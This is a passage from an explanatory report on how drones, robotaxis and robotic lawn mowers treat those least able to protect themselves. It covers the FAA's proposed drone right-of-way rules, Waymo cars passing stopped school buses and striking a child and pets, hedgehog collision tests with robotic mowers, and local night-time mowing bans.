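Drone operators also argue that they would rarely meet a crewed aircraft. Furchtgott-Roth, in a comment published by the Heritage Foundation, wrote that pilots must generally stay 500 feet above people and structures, which leaves a 100-foot buffer above the drones. That is reasonable for most traffic, but the buffer doesn't protect a crop sprayer at 10 feet. AOPA says emergency services, infrastructure inspection and seaplane flights also routinely go below 500 feet.

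The drone industry disagrees on whether detecting aircraft that do not broadcast their position is practical. In *Rulemaking Watch*, Ambrose summarised the comments that companies sent the FAA in early 2026. Wing, a drone delivery company, opposed a general requirement for detection systems because it would add weight and complexity without a matching safety benefit in every case. Amazon Prime Air used data from its own deliveries to argue that every Part 108 drone needs one, partly because birds and kites do not broadcast either.

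Amazon may have a commercial reason to favour a requirement that would burden its competitors more, but its support makes it hard to argue that the requirement is unworkable. However, two of its drones crashed into the same crane in Arizona within minutes of each other in October 2025. AOPA raised the crashes in its comments but declined to speculate about the cause.

Private pilots argue that drones should generally give way because American right-of-way rules have for decades favoured the less manoeuvrable aircraft, and many drones can stop in mid-air. AOPA added that a collision endangers the people in the crewed aircraft and nobody on the drone. It would let a drone keep priority in a few cases, such as while hovering to inspect a structure, if pilots could see it easily.

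AOPA supports portable transmitters and promised to encourage its members to buy them, but it objects to making a pilot's priority depend on a device that can fail. If a transmitter stopped working during a flight and the pilot did not notice, the pilot would still expect a drone to give way. But the drone would receive no signal, and the proposed rule would give it priority. The pilot would have less protection than under the existing rule, despite having done everything the new one required.

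The Department of Transportation tested portable devices in 2024 and found that the device's place in the cockpit, the direction it faces and the structure of the aircraft can each weaken the signal, and that the losses can multiply. AOPA found that the proposed devices would transmit only to nearby aircraft, but Part 108 does not explicitly require a drone to carry its own receiver. A drone operator who gets traffic data from ground stations could therefore miss an aircraft whose transmitter is working properly.

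A warning light could alert the pilot when the device fails. Most commenters supported the idea, according to Ambrose, but the airline pilots' union warned about distraction and a false sense of security.

Agricultural pilots object particularly to the proposed rule on shielded areas, because power lines often run beside or across the fields they spray. NAAA's *Grassroots Alert* (2025) protested that drones within 50 feet of such lines would have priority over a spray plane and would not need ADS-B In or any other means of detecting it. A pilot who bought a transmitter would therefore gain no protection near the lines, which undermines the rule's incentive to buy one. NAAA called the proposal an "existential crisis" for its industry.

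NAAA represents both drone and crewed aircraft operators. According to its *Comments on the Notice of Proposed Rulemaking for Normalizing Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2025), it represents 1,082 drone spraying operators and 1,560 operators of crewed aircraft. The share of aerial spraying operators who reported at least one unsafe encounter with a drone rose from 11% in 2023 to 16% in 2024 and 20% in 2025. These are the industry's own reports, and greater awareness may account for part of the rise. Drones already had to yield in all three years, so the figures suggest that the existing rule does not work very well.

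A balloonist may be unable to get out of a drone's way even after spotting it, because a balloon drifts with the wind and changes height slowly. EAA made this point, which is the best argument against making priority depend on equipment. Under such a rule, a balloon without a transmitter would have to get out of the drone's way, which it physically cannot do, even though the drone could easily avoid it.

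According to AIN's *FAA's BVLOS Overhaul Approaches Finish Line* (2026), balloonists also objected that the required device did not exist. Portable transmitters were already on sale, but the FAA had not approved them for general use across all types of aircraft, and GAO noted that they would also need approval from the communications regulator. Balloonists who wanted to comply therefore could not be sure that any particular device would count. An earlier FAA standard for a simple beacon had led to no products, partly because of the development costs.

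Conditional priority is easier to justify for pilots whose aircraft have a working electrical system and who could buy an approved device but refuse. Some pilots refuse for privacy reasons. GAO reported that they do not want to be tracked, and one private aviation group told GAO that pilots worry about the authorities using ADS-B to enforce noise rules. An anonymous transmitter would address much of that objection, and uAvionix advertises its devices as untraceable. But the proposal puts these pilots in the same category as the operators of at least 17,000 aircraft that, by AOPA's count, have no electrical system. Those operators can't keep their priority by installing equipment that their aircraft cannot power, and they have no alternative until the FAA approves a portable device.

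The National Business Aviation Association (NBAA, 2025) proposed making all aircraft detectable, including drones, with light portable devices where needed. It argued that the FAA could then leave the right-of-way rules unchanged, since drones would detect and avoid all other aircraft. The Commercial Drone Alliance also wanted transmitters on all crewed aircraft below 500 feet, with drones continuing to yield to aircraft that broadcast. The Small UAV Coalition, another drone industry group, wanted crewed aircraft to keep priority below that height only if they carried transmitters.

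NBAA's version fits the crop sprayer and the balloon best, because the party that can move easily also gets the information it needs. It would not cover everyone, because Congress has barred the FAA from requiring ADS-B Out on some military aircraft, including fighters and bombers, and batteries will run out. AOPA thinks drones everywhere should carry a second sensor for those cases, because the FAA has traditionally protected the least equipped aircraft. Wing's worry about weight is a fair reason to consider exceptions where aircraft that don't broadcast are rare, but the FAA would need good evidence of where those places are. In its explanation of the rule, the FAA asked the public how often aircraft fly with ADS-B switched off in controlled airspace below 500 feet, so it seems to lack some of that evidence.

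### The rule's progress

The FAA received about 3,100 comments by its October 2025 deadline, and more than half discussed right of way. Ambrose gives a figure of roughly 1.9 million from the Federal Register website, which is hard to reconcile with the agency's count. After two meetings with industry on 6 January 2026, the FAA reopened the comment period on 28 January for 14 days.

The FAA asked seven questions, nearly all about the devices, including whether suitable ones were already available, how soon manufacturers could supply others, whether they could be anonymous and whether they should warn the pilot of a fault. The questions are sensible, but the FAA asked them almost six months after it proposed a priority rule that depended on the answers.

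In the notice, the FAA also criticised commenters for wanting drones to carry the detection equipment "without offering solutions to the practical issues" that others had raised. This seems unfair to AOPA at least. It had proposed keeping the existing order of priority and requiring drones to detect aircraft that do not broadcast their position everywhere, so pilots would not have to yield to drones they cannot see. Drone operators would still bear the cost, which may be the practical issue the FAA had in mind.

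Congress had given the FAA 16 months from the proposal to issue a final rule, so the deadline was 7 December 2026. Ryan (2026), in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*, reported on 3 December that the White House office that reviews regulations had had the rule since 10 July. The final text had not been published, so nobody outside the government could tell whether the right-of-way provisions had survived. Ambrose expected the FAA to reaffirm crewed aircraft's priority in at least some low-altitude airspace and to require some form of electronic conspicuity from drones.

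In the longer term, the FAA wants all aircraft to share their positions electronically, with the first systems in place by about 2035. It believes this will need new technology for two-way communication between drones and other aircraft, but GAO also found that the agency had not set out who would develop what, or by when. GAO recommended that it do so, and the Department of Transportation agreed. Until a final rule takes effect, the FAA continues to approve flights beyond the operator's sight case by case, and small drones must still yield to all other aircraft.

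## Robotaxis, children and stopped school buses

A pilot who wants drones to give way may be able to buy a transmitter, but a young child getting off a school bus relies on the bus driver to signal for her. American school buses have flashing red lights and a stop arm, a stop sign that swings out from the left side. State laws generally require other drivers to stop and wait until the bus driver switches off the lights and pulls in the sign. Some buses also extend a long bar from the front bumper, called a crossing control arm, to keep children from walking where the driver can't see them.

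A stopped school bus's signals work much like a shared protocol, but use lights and signs rather than radio. They have a fixed meaning, and they protect children who may not understand them. A robotaxi that recognises the signals and waits doesn't have to predict what each child will do. From September 2025, Waymo's cars repeatedly failed to wait for stopped school buses.

### Atlanta, Austin and the recall

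On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car with no safety driver came out of a side street in Atlanta on the right of a stopped school bus. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the car stopped, then steered around the front of the bus, passing the crossing control arm, close to children who were getting off. It then drove away along the left side of the bus, past the stop arm.

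Waymo said that the bus was blocking a driveway the car was leaving, that the lights and stop sign were not visible, and that the car kept a safe distance from the children, according to NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show*. A car to the right of a bus may well be unable to see a stop sign on the bus's left side, but this car then drove past that side.

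NHTSA learned of the incident from the media and opened an investigation on 17 October. It thought similar incidents had likely happened before, partly because Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week.

Most of the known cases came from Austin, Texas, where the school district's buses have cameras that record passing vehicles. By 20 November the district had documented 19 violations by Waymo cars that school year. In one, according to The Robot Report, a car passed the bus while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road.

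Waymo told the district on 5 November that it had updated its software. The district's lawyer replied on 20 November that five more violations had followed, and demanded that Waymo keep its cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until it could guarantee that they would obey the law. A district official told School Transportation News that Waymo "disagreed" (*Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*). The head of NHTSA's defects office emailed Waymo to ask whether it had stopped operating at those times and whether it planned a recall (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*).

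Waymo announced a recall in early December. Its filing, published as NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), covers 3,067 vehicles and explains the fault. Waymo had designed its cars to avoid holding up priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. In August 2025 it released software with a new method for predicting what other road users would do. A car running this software would stop for a school bus, wrongly calculate that it might be in the bus's way, and drive on to clear the path despite the explicit signal to stay stopped.

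According to Waymo, the older software had the same feature for making way but did not behave like this. The company's cars had driven more than 100 million miles by July 2025, but those miles came before the release that caused the problem, which limits what the driving record can show. Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who has worked on self-driving car safety for about 30 years, makes the general point in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that miles driven on earlier software did not predict how new software would behave around school buses.

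The fix stopped the software from prioritizing the other vehicle's progress over waiting for a school bus. Waymo installed it across the fleet between 5 and 17 November, so the five violations in the lawyer's letter may have involved cars that did not have it yet. The company knew of 12 citations linked to the fault and no collisions. It told Axios that its cars now did better than human drivers in these situations and that it would not suspend service (*Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*).

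### The remote assistant's answer

The violations continued in January 2026. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but cannot issue regulations, described one of them in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January, a school bus in Austin was picking up students with its red lights flashing and two stop arms out. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars then passed the bus on its own side of the road. The Waymo car sent a question to the company's remote assistance staff: "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car passed the bus. A staff member in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the Waymo car drove past the stop arms. A car behind it did the same, and nobody was hurt.

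School Bus Fleet's headline, *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo's Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026), overstates the evidence. The human agent's answer was wrong, but the NTSB's account is preliminary and does not give a probable cause. It doesn't explain why the agent gave that answer, what the agent could see, or why one wrong answer was enough to let the car proceed.

This failure also differed from the one in the recall. In the autumn, cars had moved off because the software calculated that they were in the way. This time the car stopped, requested help and received bad advice. Even if the November update worked exactly as Waymo described, it might not have prevented this failure.

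During the San Francisco power cut a month earlier, requests for remote confirmation had piled up and left cars blocking the streets. In Austin the reply came in time but was wrong. Waymo could reduce this risk by treating a remote "No" more cautiously than a "Yes". If a car has detected something that might be a stop arm, a "No" could require a second opinion, or the car could wait until the bus moves. A mistaken "Yes" would delay the passengers and the traffic behind by perhaps a minute, while a mistaken "No" sends a car past children. Before the January incident, NHTSA had asked in its *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) what criteria the software and the remote staff used to decide that a car could proceed.

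A radio signal from the bus would give the car a second source of information. School Bus Fleet reported in October 2026 on a product that sends in-vehicle alerts to drivers approaching a stopped school bus. Equipping buses is easier to defend than asking children to carry beacons, because the cost falls on a school district rather than on each child. But a robotaxi would still have to recognise the lights and the arm on any bus without a transmitter.

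### Whether the fix worked

In November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to assess the recall remedy. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reported that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo said the update was complete. Six of the recorded violations were in Atlanta. The public filing does not give the total, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026).

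This shows that the update did not end the violations, but not that they became more frequent. The faulty software was in wide use for only about two months before the fix, while the period afterwards includes most of a school year. Most of the incidents could have happened after the fix even if each car was breaking the law less often.

Waymo replied that it had received no school bus citation since March 2026, according to *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo* (St-Pierre, 2026). That is encouraging, but Waymo is cited only for violations that someone catches. Koopman points out that Austin's cases came to light mainly because its buses have cameras, whereas Atlanta's were noticed by people who happened to be watching.

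Human drivers often pass stopped school buses. Five of the six vehicles that passed the bus on 12 January were not Waymo's, and School Bus Fleet reported thousands of violations in Austin that school year, the vast majority by human drivers. But there are far more human drivers than robotaxis, so a fair comparison needs the number of violations per encounter with a stopped bus. NHTSA asked Waymo for the number of encounters. Waymo claims a better record than human drivers, and Koopman's "back-of-the-envelope" estimate was that its record was perhaps ten times worse, but neither claim is much use without the underlying figures.

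Koopman also argues that a person who broke this law dozens of times would probably have lost their licence, while state regulators took no visible action against Waymo. The comparison is not quite fair, because the same software drives thousands of cars and covers far more miles than any person could. A reader of Koopman's article objected more broadly that cars that are much safer overall may be worth having even if they do worse in a few rare situations. Waymo says its cars have 12 times fewer crashes that injure pedestrians than human drivers do.

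That would be a good reason not to ban robotaxis, but the district had only asked Waymo to keep them off the road for about eight hours on school days until it fixed a known fault. Koopman mentions less disruptive options, such as putting safety drivers in the cars or using bus-tracking apps to route around stopped buses. Either would have cost Waymo money or delayed its passengers. Waymo instead continued as before, which left the remaining risk with the children, who had no part in the decision.

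### The Santa Monica collision

NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) describes a collision with a child in Santa Monica, where there was no school bus to signal traffic to stop. At about 8:30 a.m. on 23 January 2026, a Waymo car dropped off a passenger in front of an elementary school, turned left and drove north with nobody inside. Five vehicles were queuing in the opposite lane. A nine-year-old girl got out of the far side of the last one, went around its front and crossed quickly between it and a large SUV. The Waymo car braked but hit her near its right headlight. She fell, then walked to the kerb with minor injuries. A remote agent called 911.

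NHTSA had described the SUV that hid the girl as double-parked, but the NTSB describes it as waiting in line at a stop sign. Police told the Santa Monica Daily Press that she had crossed outside the crosswalk and away from the crossing guard (*Federal safety board releases preliminary findings in Waymo-student collision near elementary school*).

According to Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026), the car detected her as soon as she began to emerge and slowed from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. The company added that, in its peer-reviewed model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph.

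In Axios' *Robot vs. human* (2026), Koopman objects that a careful driver would have avoided the emergency by adjusting to the chaos of a school drop-off or taking another route. Missy Cummings, a former safety adviser at NHTSA, wanted Waymo to release video showing what the girl was doing before she emerged.

Waymo did not name its model, but it was probably the one described in *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*, a 2022 Waymo paper by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues. That model represents an unimpaired driver who always watches the danger, which no real driver does. In simulations of 16 conflicts based on fatal crashes, the model avoided 10 collisions and Waymo's software avoided 12.

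That is a demanding test of reactions, but it doesn't address Koopman's question. Scanlon and colleagues distinguish collision avoidance, meaning emergency braking or steering once a conflict begins, from conflict avoidance, which includes obeying speed limits and allowing for blocked views. Their model tests only collision avoidance. The simulated human starts at the robotaxi's speed, so if this model produced the 14 mph figure, its driver could not have slowed down for the school beforehand. In June, Waymo (2026) introduced a newer reference model, which the company also uses to assess how well its cars avoid crashes.

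### Slowing down before a child is visible

A car's stopping distance is d = vt + v²/2a, where v is its speed, t is the delay before it brakes and a is its deceleration. The car covers vt during the delay and v²/2a while braking. The table uses a delay of 0.5 seconds and hard braking at 7 m/s². The last column gives the car's speed when it reaches a child who appears 8 metres ahead and stays in its path.

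| Initial speed | Distance during delay | Braking distance | Total | Speed on reaching the child |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 15 mph | 3.4 m | 3.2 m | 6.6 m | Stops in time |
| 17 mph | 3.8 m | 4.1 m | 7.9 m | Stops just in time |
| 20 mph | 4.5 m | 5.7 m | 10.2 m | 12 mph |
| 25 mph | 5.6 m | 8.9 m | 14.5 m | 21 mph |

Going from 17 to 25 mph raises the speed by less than half but the stopping distance by more than 80%, because braking distance grows with the square of the speed. Faster reactions cannot make up for this, since even with no delay the car travelling at 25 mph would need 8.9 metres to stop and would hit the child.

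The same formula gives a rough check on Waymo's comparison. Under these assumptions, a car that slows from 17 to 6 mph covers about 7.4 metres between the child's appearance and the impact. A human driver braking equally hard from the same speed over the same distance would hit her at 14 mph if the delay were about 0.8 seconds. Waymo's comparison therefore implies that its car reacts roughly 0.3 seconds sooner than the human. The next table keeps the 7.4 metres and changes the human driver's initial speed.

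| Driver | Initial speed | Delay | Speed at contact |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Waymo's car | 17 mph | 0.5 s | 6 mph |
| Waymo's modelled human | 17 mph | 0.8 s | 14 mph |
| Same human at the speed limit | 25 mph | 0.8 s | 25 mph |
| Same human, having slowed down | 13 mph | 0.8 s | Stops about 0.35 m short |

The third row supports Waymo, because a driver doing the legal 25 mph would have hit the girl before starting to brake. Riggs, a University of San Francisco academic, similarly says in KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School* that Waymo's cars keep to the speed limit in school zones, that many people don't, and that a faster car would have done more harm.

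The fourth row supports Koopman. A human with slower reactions than the software could have stopped in time by driving 4 mph slower. Waymo's car could also have stopped in time from 15 mph, which was the speed limit until about 40 feet before the crash. These are estimates rather than a reconstruction, but changing the software's assumed delay to 0.3 or 0.7 seconds changes the highest speed from which the human could have stopped by less than 1 mph. The girl had also nearly crossed the car's path, since she came from its left and its right side hit her. A slower car would have reached her later and might have missed her even without stopping.

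Until a child comes into view, a car can only adjust how it drives past the place she might come from. If she runs out from behind the SUV at 3 metres per second, and the SUV's edge is 1.5 metres from the car's path, she is in the path after half a second, just as the brakes come on. To be sure of stopping in time, the car must already be going slowly enough to stop before the nearest gap where a child could emerge. Dresner and Stone's intersection manager similarly kept space clear wherever a human driver could be.

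Following that rule around every parked car in a city would slow traffic to a crawl, but near a school at drop-off time, driving at 13 mph instead of 17 adds only about four seconds per 100 metres. The car also had plenty of warning that children might be near. NHTSA mentions the time of day, other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles, and the car had just stopped outside the school. The agency is investigating whether the car was appropriately cautious in those circumstances and how Waymo intends its cars to behave around schools, and a faster reaction time would not settle either question.

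### Detecting children and reassuring parents

Slowing down helps only if the software recognises a child once she is in view. Waymo says its software did so at once in Santa Monica, but in older research, camera-based detectors often did worse with children than with adults. In *Age and Gender Bias in Pedestrian Detection Algorithms*, Brandao (2019) tested 24 leading detectors on a set of photographs, and all of them missed children more often than adults. In *Dark-Skin Individuals Are at More Risk on the Street*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested eight detectors on larger sets of street images and found that the miss rate was, on average, about 20 percentage points higher for children than for adults.

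Size is probably part of the reason. A child 1.1 metres tall appears as tall in an image as a 1.7-metre adult standing about one and a half times as far away. If a detector can only detect people who fill a certain number of pixels, it will detect a child later than an adult, when the car has less room to stop.

Both studies are now dated and tested research software on single images, so they do not measure how often a robotaxi in 2026 fails to detect pedestrians. Waymo's cars also use lidar, which measures distance with lasers, and track people from one moment to the next. The studies do show that detection can be much worse for children than the average for all pedestrians suggests. A company that wants to demonstrate safety near schools should therefore publish separate results for children, including those who are partly hidden, crouching or on the ground.

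*Father Says Waymo Car Nearly Hit Toddler* (Maxwell, 2026) reports both accounts of a disputed incident in San Francisco's Noe Valley on 28 August 2026. Ben Fisher was crossing Sanchez Street with his two-year-old daughter when she fell. He said that a Waymo car waiting at a stop sign began to move into the intersection as she stumbled, so he ran forward with her stroller and put himself between her and the car. The car stopped about 13 feet away. Fisher believed his daughter could easily have been killed.

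Waymo said that its sensors had detected them and that the car had stopped before Fisher pushed the stroller in front of it. Video from the car could probably settle whether it stopped before or after he stepped in. Under the same assumptions as before, a car going 10 mph needs about 12 feet to stop, and this one was pulling away from a stop sign, so it may well have been going slower. It is quite plausible that the car would have stopped even if he had not stepped in.

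Fisher had no good way to know that. He saw the car signal that it was yielding to pedestrians, but he did not wait to see whether it would stop. That seems reasonable, since waiting would have meant trusting a machine's message with his daughter's life. His daughter could not have acted on the message herself. Waymo said the car had operated safely and that the company was still working on how its cars communicate their movements to people nearby.

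## Animals, robotaxis and robotic lawn mowers

The father in Noe Valley could step between a robotaxi and his daughter, but most animals that meet a machine at night have nobody with them. A hedgehog's usual defence is to stop moving and rely on its spines, which deters many predators but adds to the danger from a robotic lawn mower. These mowers cut grass without supervision and are quiet enough to run after dark, when hedgehogs feed on the same lawns.

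Robotic mowers are far simpler than robotaxis, but there is better evidence about how mowers affect animals. Researchers have driven mowers into dead hedgehogs hundreds of times in controlled tests, while most of what the public knows about robotaxis and pets comes from individual accidents.

### Testing mowers on hedgehogs

For *Wildlife Conservation at a Garden Level* (2021), Rasmussen, Schrøder and colleagues tested 18 mowers on hedgehogs that had died at Danish rescue centres. They usually placed the carcass on a lawn three metres in front of the mower, so that the machine reached it at full speed with its blades turning. They tested each mower on four carcasses, from a juvenile under 200 grams to an adult of at least 900 grams, with each carcass in three positions, for a total of 216 tests.

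No mower turned away before touching the animal, not even the models with cameras or ultrasonic sensors. None detected the smallest juveniles, although some drove over them without the blades reaching them. Many mowers nudged the larger carcasses and then changed direction, while others climbed on top of them. A safety mechanism stops the blades when something lifts the machine, and sometimes it worked in time. When it did not, the injuries ranged from small punctures to severed legs, disembowelment and one partial decapitation. But some models consistently did no damage.

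*Testing the Impact of Robotic Lawn Mowers on European Hedgehogs* (Rasmussen, Schrøder and colleagues, 2023) describes a second round of tests, which covered 19 models and six positions. It used only carcasses of 250 to 600 grams, the size of a young hedgehog that has recently left its mother. One mower turned away without contact, but it drove over the carcass when the researchers repeated the test. They suspect it first turned away because it had detected something larger in the background, perhaps their camera. The newer models generally did less harm than the older ones, and four of the 19 caused few or no injuries.

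Most of the 2023 tests took place at the headquarters of Husqvarna, which makes mowers. Husqvarna and STIHL were the only manufacturers that agreed to supply machines. The manufacturers' involvement is a reason to repeat the tests independently, but it doesn't explain the results, since Husqvarna's own machines had to touch the animals too.

The two rounds of tests gave different results on which design features help. In 2021, mowers with pivoting blades, which fold away when they hit something hard, did significantly less damage than mowers with fixed blades. Skid plates and front-wheel drive also seemed to help. In 2023, Rasmussen and colleagues found no good evidence that any feature mattered. Part of the difference is probably due to the statistical methods. The 2021 analysis treated collisions as independent, although each machine accounted for twelve of them, while the 2023 analysis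 allowed for differences between models. The 2023 tests also included only two mowers with fixed blades, so they could hardly have settled whether pivoting blades are safer. For now, buyers can't reliably pick a safe mower from its specifications, so somebody has to test each model.

### How live hedgehogs react

Tests with hedgehog carcasses are realistic only if live hedgehogs also stay in place when a mower approaches. In *Facing Danger*, Rasmussen, Schrøder and colleagues (2023) drove a mower without blades towards 50 rescued hedgehogs, twice each. They placed each animal upright with its head tucked in, and stopped the mower half a metre away (one metre for the first ten animals).

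In 43 of the 100 encounters, the hedgehog was still in its original posture when the mower arrived. It ran away in 15, curled up in one, and in the rest stayed upright but lifted its head or turned. The mower started 5.75 metres away and moved at 0.38 metres per second, so the hedgehog had about 14 seconds to leave.

These figures may overstate how often hedgehogs keep their heads tucked in, because the researchers had put them in that posture. Several German authorities say that hedgehogs curl up in front of mowers, but this happened only once in the study. An upright hedgehog that stays put is also in the mower's path, so the difference matters little for the animal's safety, but it does matter for designing a realistic test.

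The hedgehogs behaved more cautiously in their second encounter. Rasmussen and colleagues suggest that they might learn to avoid mowers after a harmless first meeting. But a hedgehog must survive the first meeting to learn from it, and younger animals were bolder than adults.

### A proposed safety test

Rasmussen and colleagues used these results to design a standard test for the European rules on mower safety. The test would replace carcasses with two sizes of dummy that manufacturers could print. The smaller would represent a juvenile under 400 grams and the larger an adult over 600 grams. A mower would approach each dummy 20 times in each of three upright positions. The researchers would score each approach on the scale they had used for the carcasses.

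| Score | What the mower does | Consequence in the proposed test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | Turns away without contact | Counts as safe |
| 1 | Touches the hedgehog lightly, then turns away | Counts as safe |
| 2 | Tips or partly lifts the hedgehog, then turns away | Counts as safe |
| 3 | Drives over it without breaking the skin | No safety label |
| 4 | Drives over it and cuts it | Fails |

A manufacturer could earn the label with a mower that bumps into every hedgehog it meets, as long as the mower then turns away. That is a sensible compromise when almost no machine could do better, but a mower that detects animals from a distance would be preferable.

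The number of trials limits what a pass can establish. If a mower injured nothing in 60 approaches, its true injury rate for that dummy could still be as high as about 5%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, a hedgehog that met the mower ten times would have a 40% chance of injury. A pass would rule out the worst machines but would not show that a mower is safe to leave running all night.

The proposal also has no dummy for juveniles under 200 grams, which none of the 18 mowers in the first study detected. It specifies the mat, the distance and the camera positions, but not the lighting. The researchers tested in daylight, which was reasonable for mowers that mostly react to touch. A newer mower that relies on a camera might pass the test in daylight and still miss a hedgehog at night.

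### Injuries in German gardens

Collision tests can show that a mower can cut a hedgehog, but not how often it happens. *Occurrence and Characteristics of Cut Injuries in Hedgehogs in Germany* (Berger, 2023) covers 370 hedgehogs with cuts, reported by 71 rescuers over 16 months. At least 175 died, including 115 that vets or carers put down. Berger gives the mortality rate as at least 47%, but it was 59% among the 295 animals with a known outcome. About 60% had wounds more than twelve hours old when found.

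Those figures cover all garden tools, including trimmers and scythes. To look for signs of robotic mowers' share, Berger compared injuries by day of the week. German noise rules forbid other powered garden tools on Sundays, so if those tools caused most of the cuts, people should find fewer freshly injured hedgehogs that day. The numbers did not fall on Sundays, which Berger takes as a hint that robotic mowers caused many of the injuries.

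It is a clever idea, but the evidence is thin. Only 121 hedgehogs had fresh wounds, or about 17 for each day of the week, and the differences between days were small enough to be due to chance. People also spend more time in their gardens at weekends, so they find more animals. Berger gathered the reports through a Facebook group for people who had handled injured hedgehogs, which also makes the rise in reports from 2022 to 2023 hard to interpret. The real number of injuries could easily be much higher, because many hurt hedgehogs hide and die unseen, and several large rescue centres were too busy to take part.

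### Night-time bans

When Berger wrote, campaigns for night-time bans in Germany had all failed, partly for lack of data. But Mainz has banned robotic mowers from half an hour before sunset to half an hour after sunrise since April 2025, according to the City of Mainz's *General ruling on the use of robotic lawnmowers remains in force* (2026). The City of Erlangen's *Hedgehog nature conservation* (2026) describes a ban there from 7 p.m. to 8 a.m., introduced in February 2026. The Kassel district introduced its own ban in July 2026, and n-tv's *Schutz für Igel* (2026) says it was not the first in the state of Hesse.

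Germany has no national ban on running robot mowers at night. A draft ban lapsed when the governing coalition collapsed, according to the Deutscher Tierschutzbund's *Associations call for a ban on night-time driving for robot mowers*. Twelve animal and nature groups have since asked the agriculture minister for a ban.

A decree from the City of Chemnitz sets out the legal reasoning in detail. German conservation law forbids injuring or killing any hedgehog, and the courts read this as protecting each animal. Chemnitz therefore did not have to prove that mowers were reducing the hedgehog population, which would have been difficult because habitat loss and a shortage of insects also affect it. The city still cited local rescue centres, which treated at least 47 hedgehogs for cuts from garden tools in 2024. At least 24 of them died.

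Chemnitz will exempt owners who prove that their mower poses no danger to hedgehogs and other small vertebrates. This puts the burden on the person who introduces the machine, whereas the draft American drone rule made a pilot's priority depend on buying a transmitter. The exemption also gives manufacturers a reason to build mowers that detect animals, and a standard test would give owners a practical way to prove that their mowers are safe.

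The government of the Swiss canton of Bern reached the opposite conclusion in November 2026. Tierwelt's *Mähroboter und Igel* (2026) reports that the government opposed a night-time ban because injuring a hedgehog was already an offence and the authorities lacked the staff to enforce a new rule. It preferred to educate owners and to punish actual harm rather than behaviour that might cause it. The cantonal parliament had not yet decided.

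Bern's alternative of punishing owners for injuries is even harder to enforce than a night ban. The authorities would have to find a hedgehog that has probably crawled away, and then work out which mower cut it. Chemnitz made this argument for its own ban. Bern is right that staff won't patrol gardens at midnight, but a neighbour can report a mower running at night without finding an injured animal, and many owners would presumably comply once they knew the rule.

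A night-time ban barely inconveniences owners, because the mower can cut the same grass by day, but it doesn't protect animals that are active in daylight. *Das Aus für Rasenmähroboter* (2026), an article in the German legal journal PUBLICUS, argues that running a robotic mower at any hour already breaks German law, because the machines constantly kill small animals, including amphibians and insects. But if insects count, ordinary lawn mowers would seem to be illegal too.

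### Robotaxis and pets

On 27 October 2025, shortly before midnight, a Waymo car killed KitKat, a cat that lived in a corner shop in San Francisco's Mission District and was well known in the neighbourhood. Waymo said the cat darted under the car as the car pulled away after stopping to pick up passengers. The company expressed sympathy and promised a donation to an animal organisation. Security footage that the *New York Times* later published showed a woman crouching beside the stopped car and trying to coax the cat out before the car drove off.

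The woman was doing much the same as the father in Noe Valley, and a human driver might well have noticed her and waited. The car needed either a sensor that covers the space under it or software that tracks an animal after it goes out of view. It could also have stayed put because a person was crouching next to a wheel, without determining why she was there.

On 30 November 2025, another Waymo car in San Francisco hit a small dog that was off its lead, and a vet later put the dog down. A Waymo car had also killed a small dog in the city in May 2023, with a safety driver at the wheel. Waymo said the software had identified that dog when it ran out from behind a parked vehicle, but the car could not avoid it. Better detection might have saved KitKat, but the dog in 2023, like the girl in Santa Monica, needed a car that was already going slowly.

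Jackie Fielder, who represents the Mission on the city's governing board, responded to KitKat's death by calling for local voters to decide whether robotaxis could operate. Few animals have that kind of support. If the car had run over a stray, perhaps nobody would have asked Waymo to explain.

### What collision data record about animals

American companies have had to report crashes involving automated vehicles to NHTSA since 2021. The reporting form lists "animal" among the things a car can hit, so some collisions with animals appear in public data. But the reporting thresholds are based on harm to people and property. A collision with a pedestrian or cyclist requires a prompt report, while a dead pet counts mainly as damaged property. Since June 2025, minor crashes have generally required a report only if the damage is likely to exceed $1,000, and many cats would be valued at less than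 that.

Dogs, deer and pigeons also share a single category in the data. The data do not include the number of animals the cars avoided, or any animals a car hit without detecting the contact. Waymo's published comparisons with human drivers focus on crashes that injure people.

Data on human drivers is no better. British law requires a driver who hits a dog, a horse or a farm animal to stop and, if necessary, report it, but not a driver who hits a cat. The law covers farm animals and dogs because they were valuable or might cause further accidents, so the records largely reflect what animals are worth to people. Without figures on how often human drivers hit cats, nobody can tell whether robotaxis are more or less dangerous to cats than ordinary cars are.

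Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, called Waymo's cars "pet destroyers" in October 2026, Price (2026) reported in *Elon Musk calls Waymo cars 'pet destroyers'*. He was promoting a Tesla update meant to detect animals at night. *Elon Musk calls Waymo robotaxis 'pet destroyers'* (2026) quotes him as saying that Waymo's cars "do run over a lot of pets", though he allowed that the company might have improved. To support a comparison, he would have needed the number of animals each company's cars hit per mile, preferably on similar streets at similar hours.

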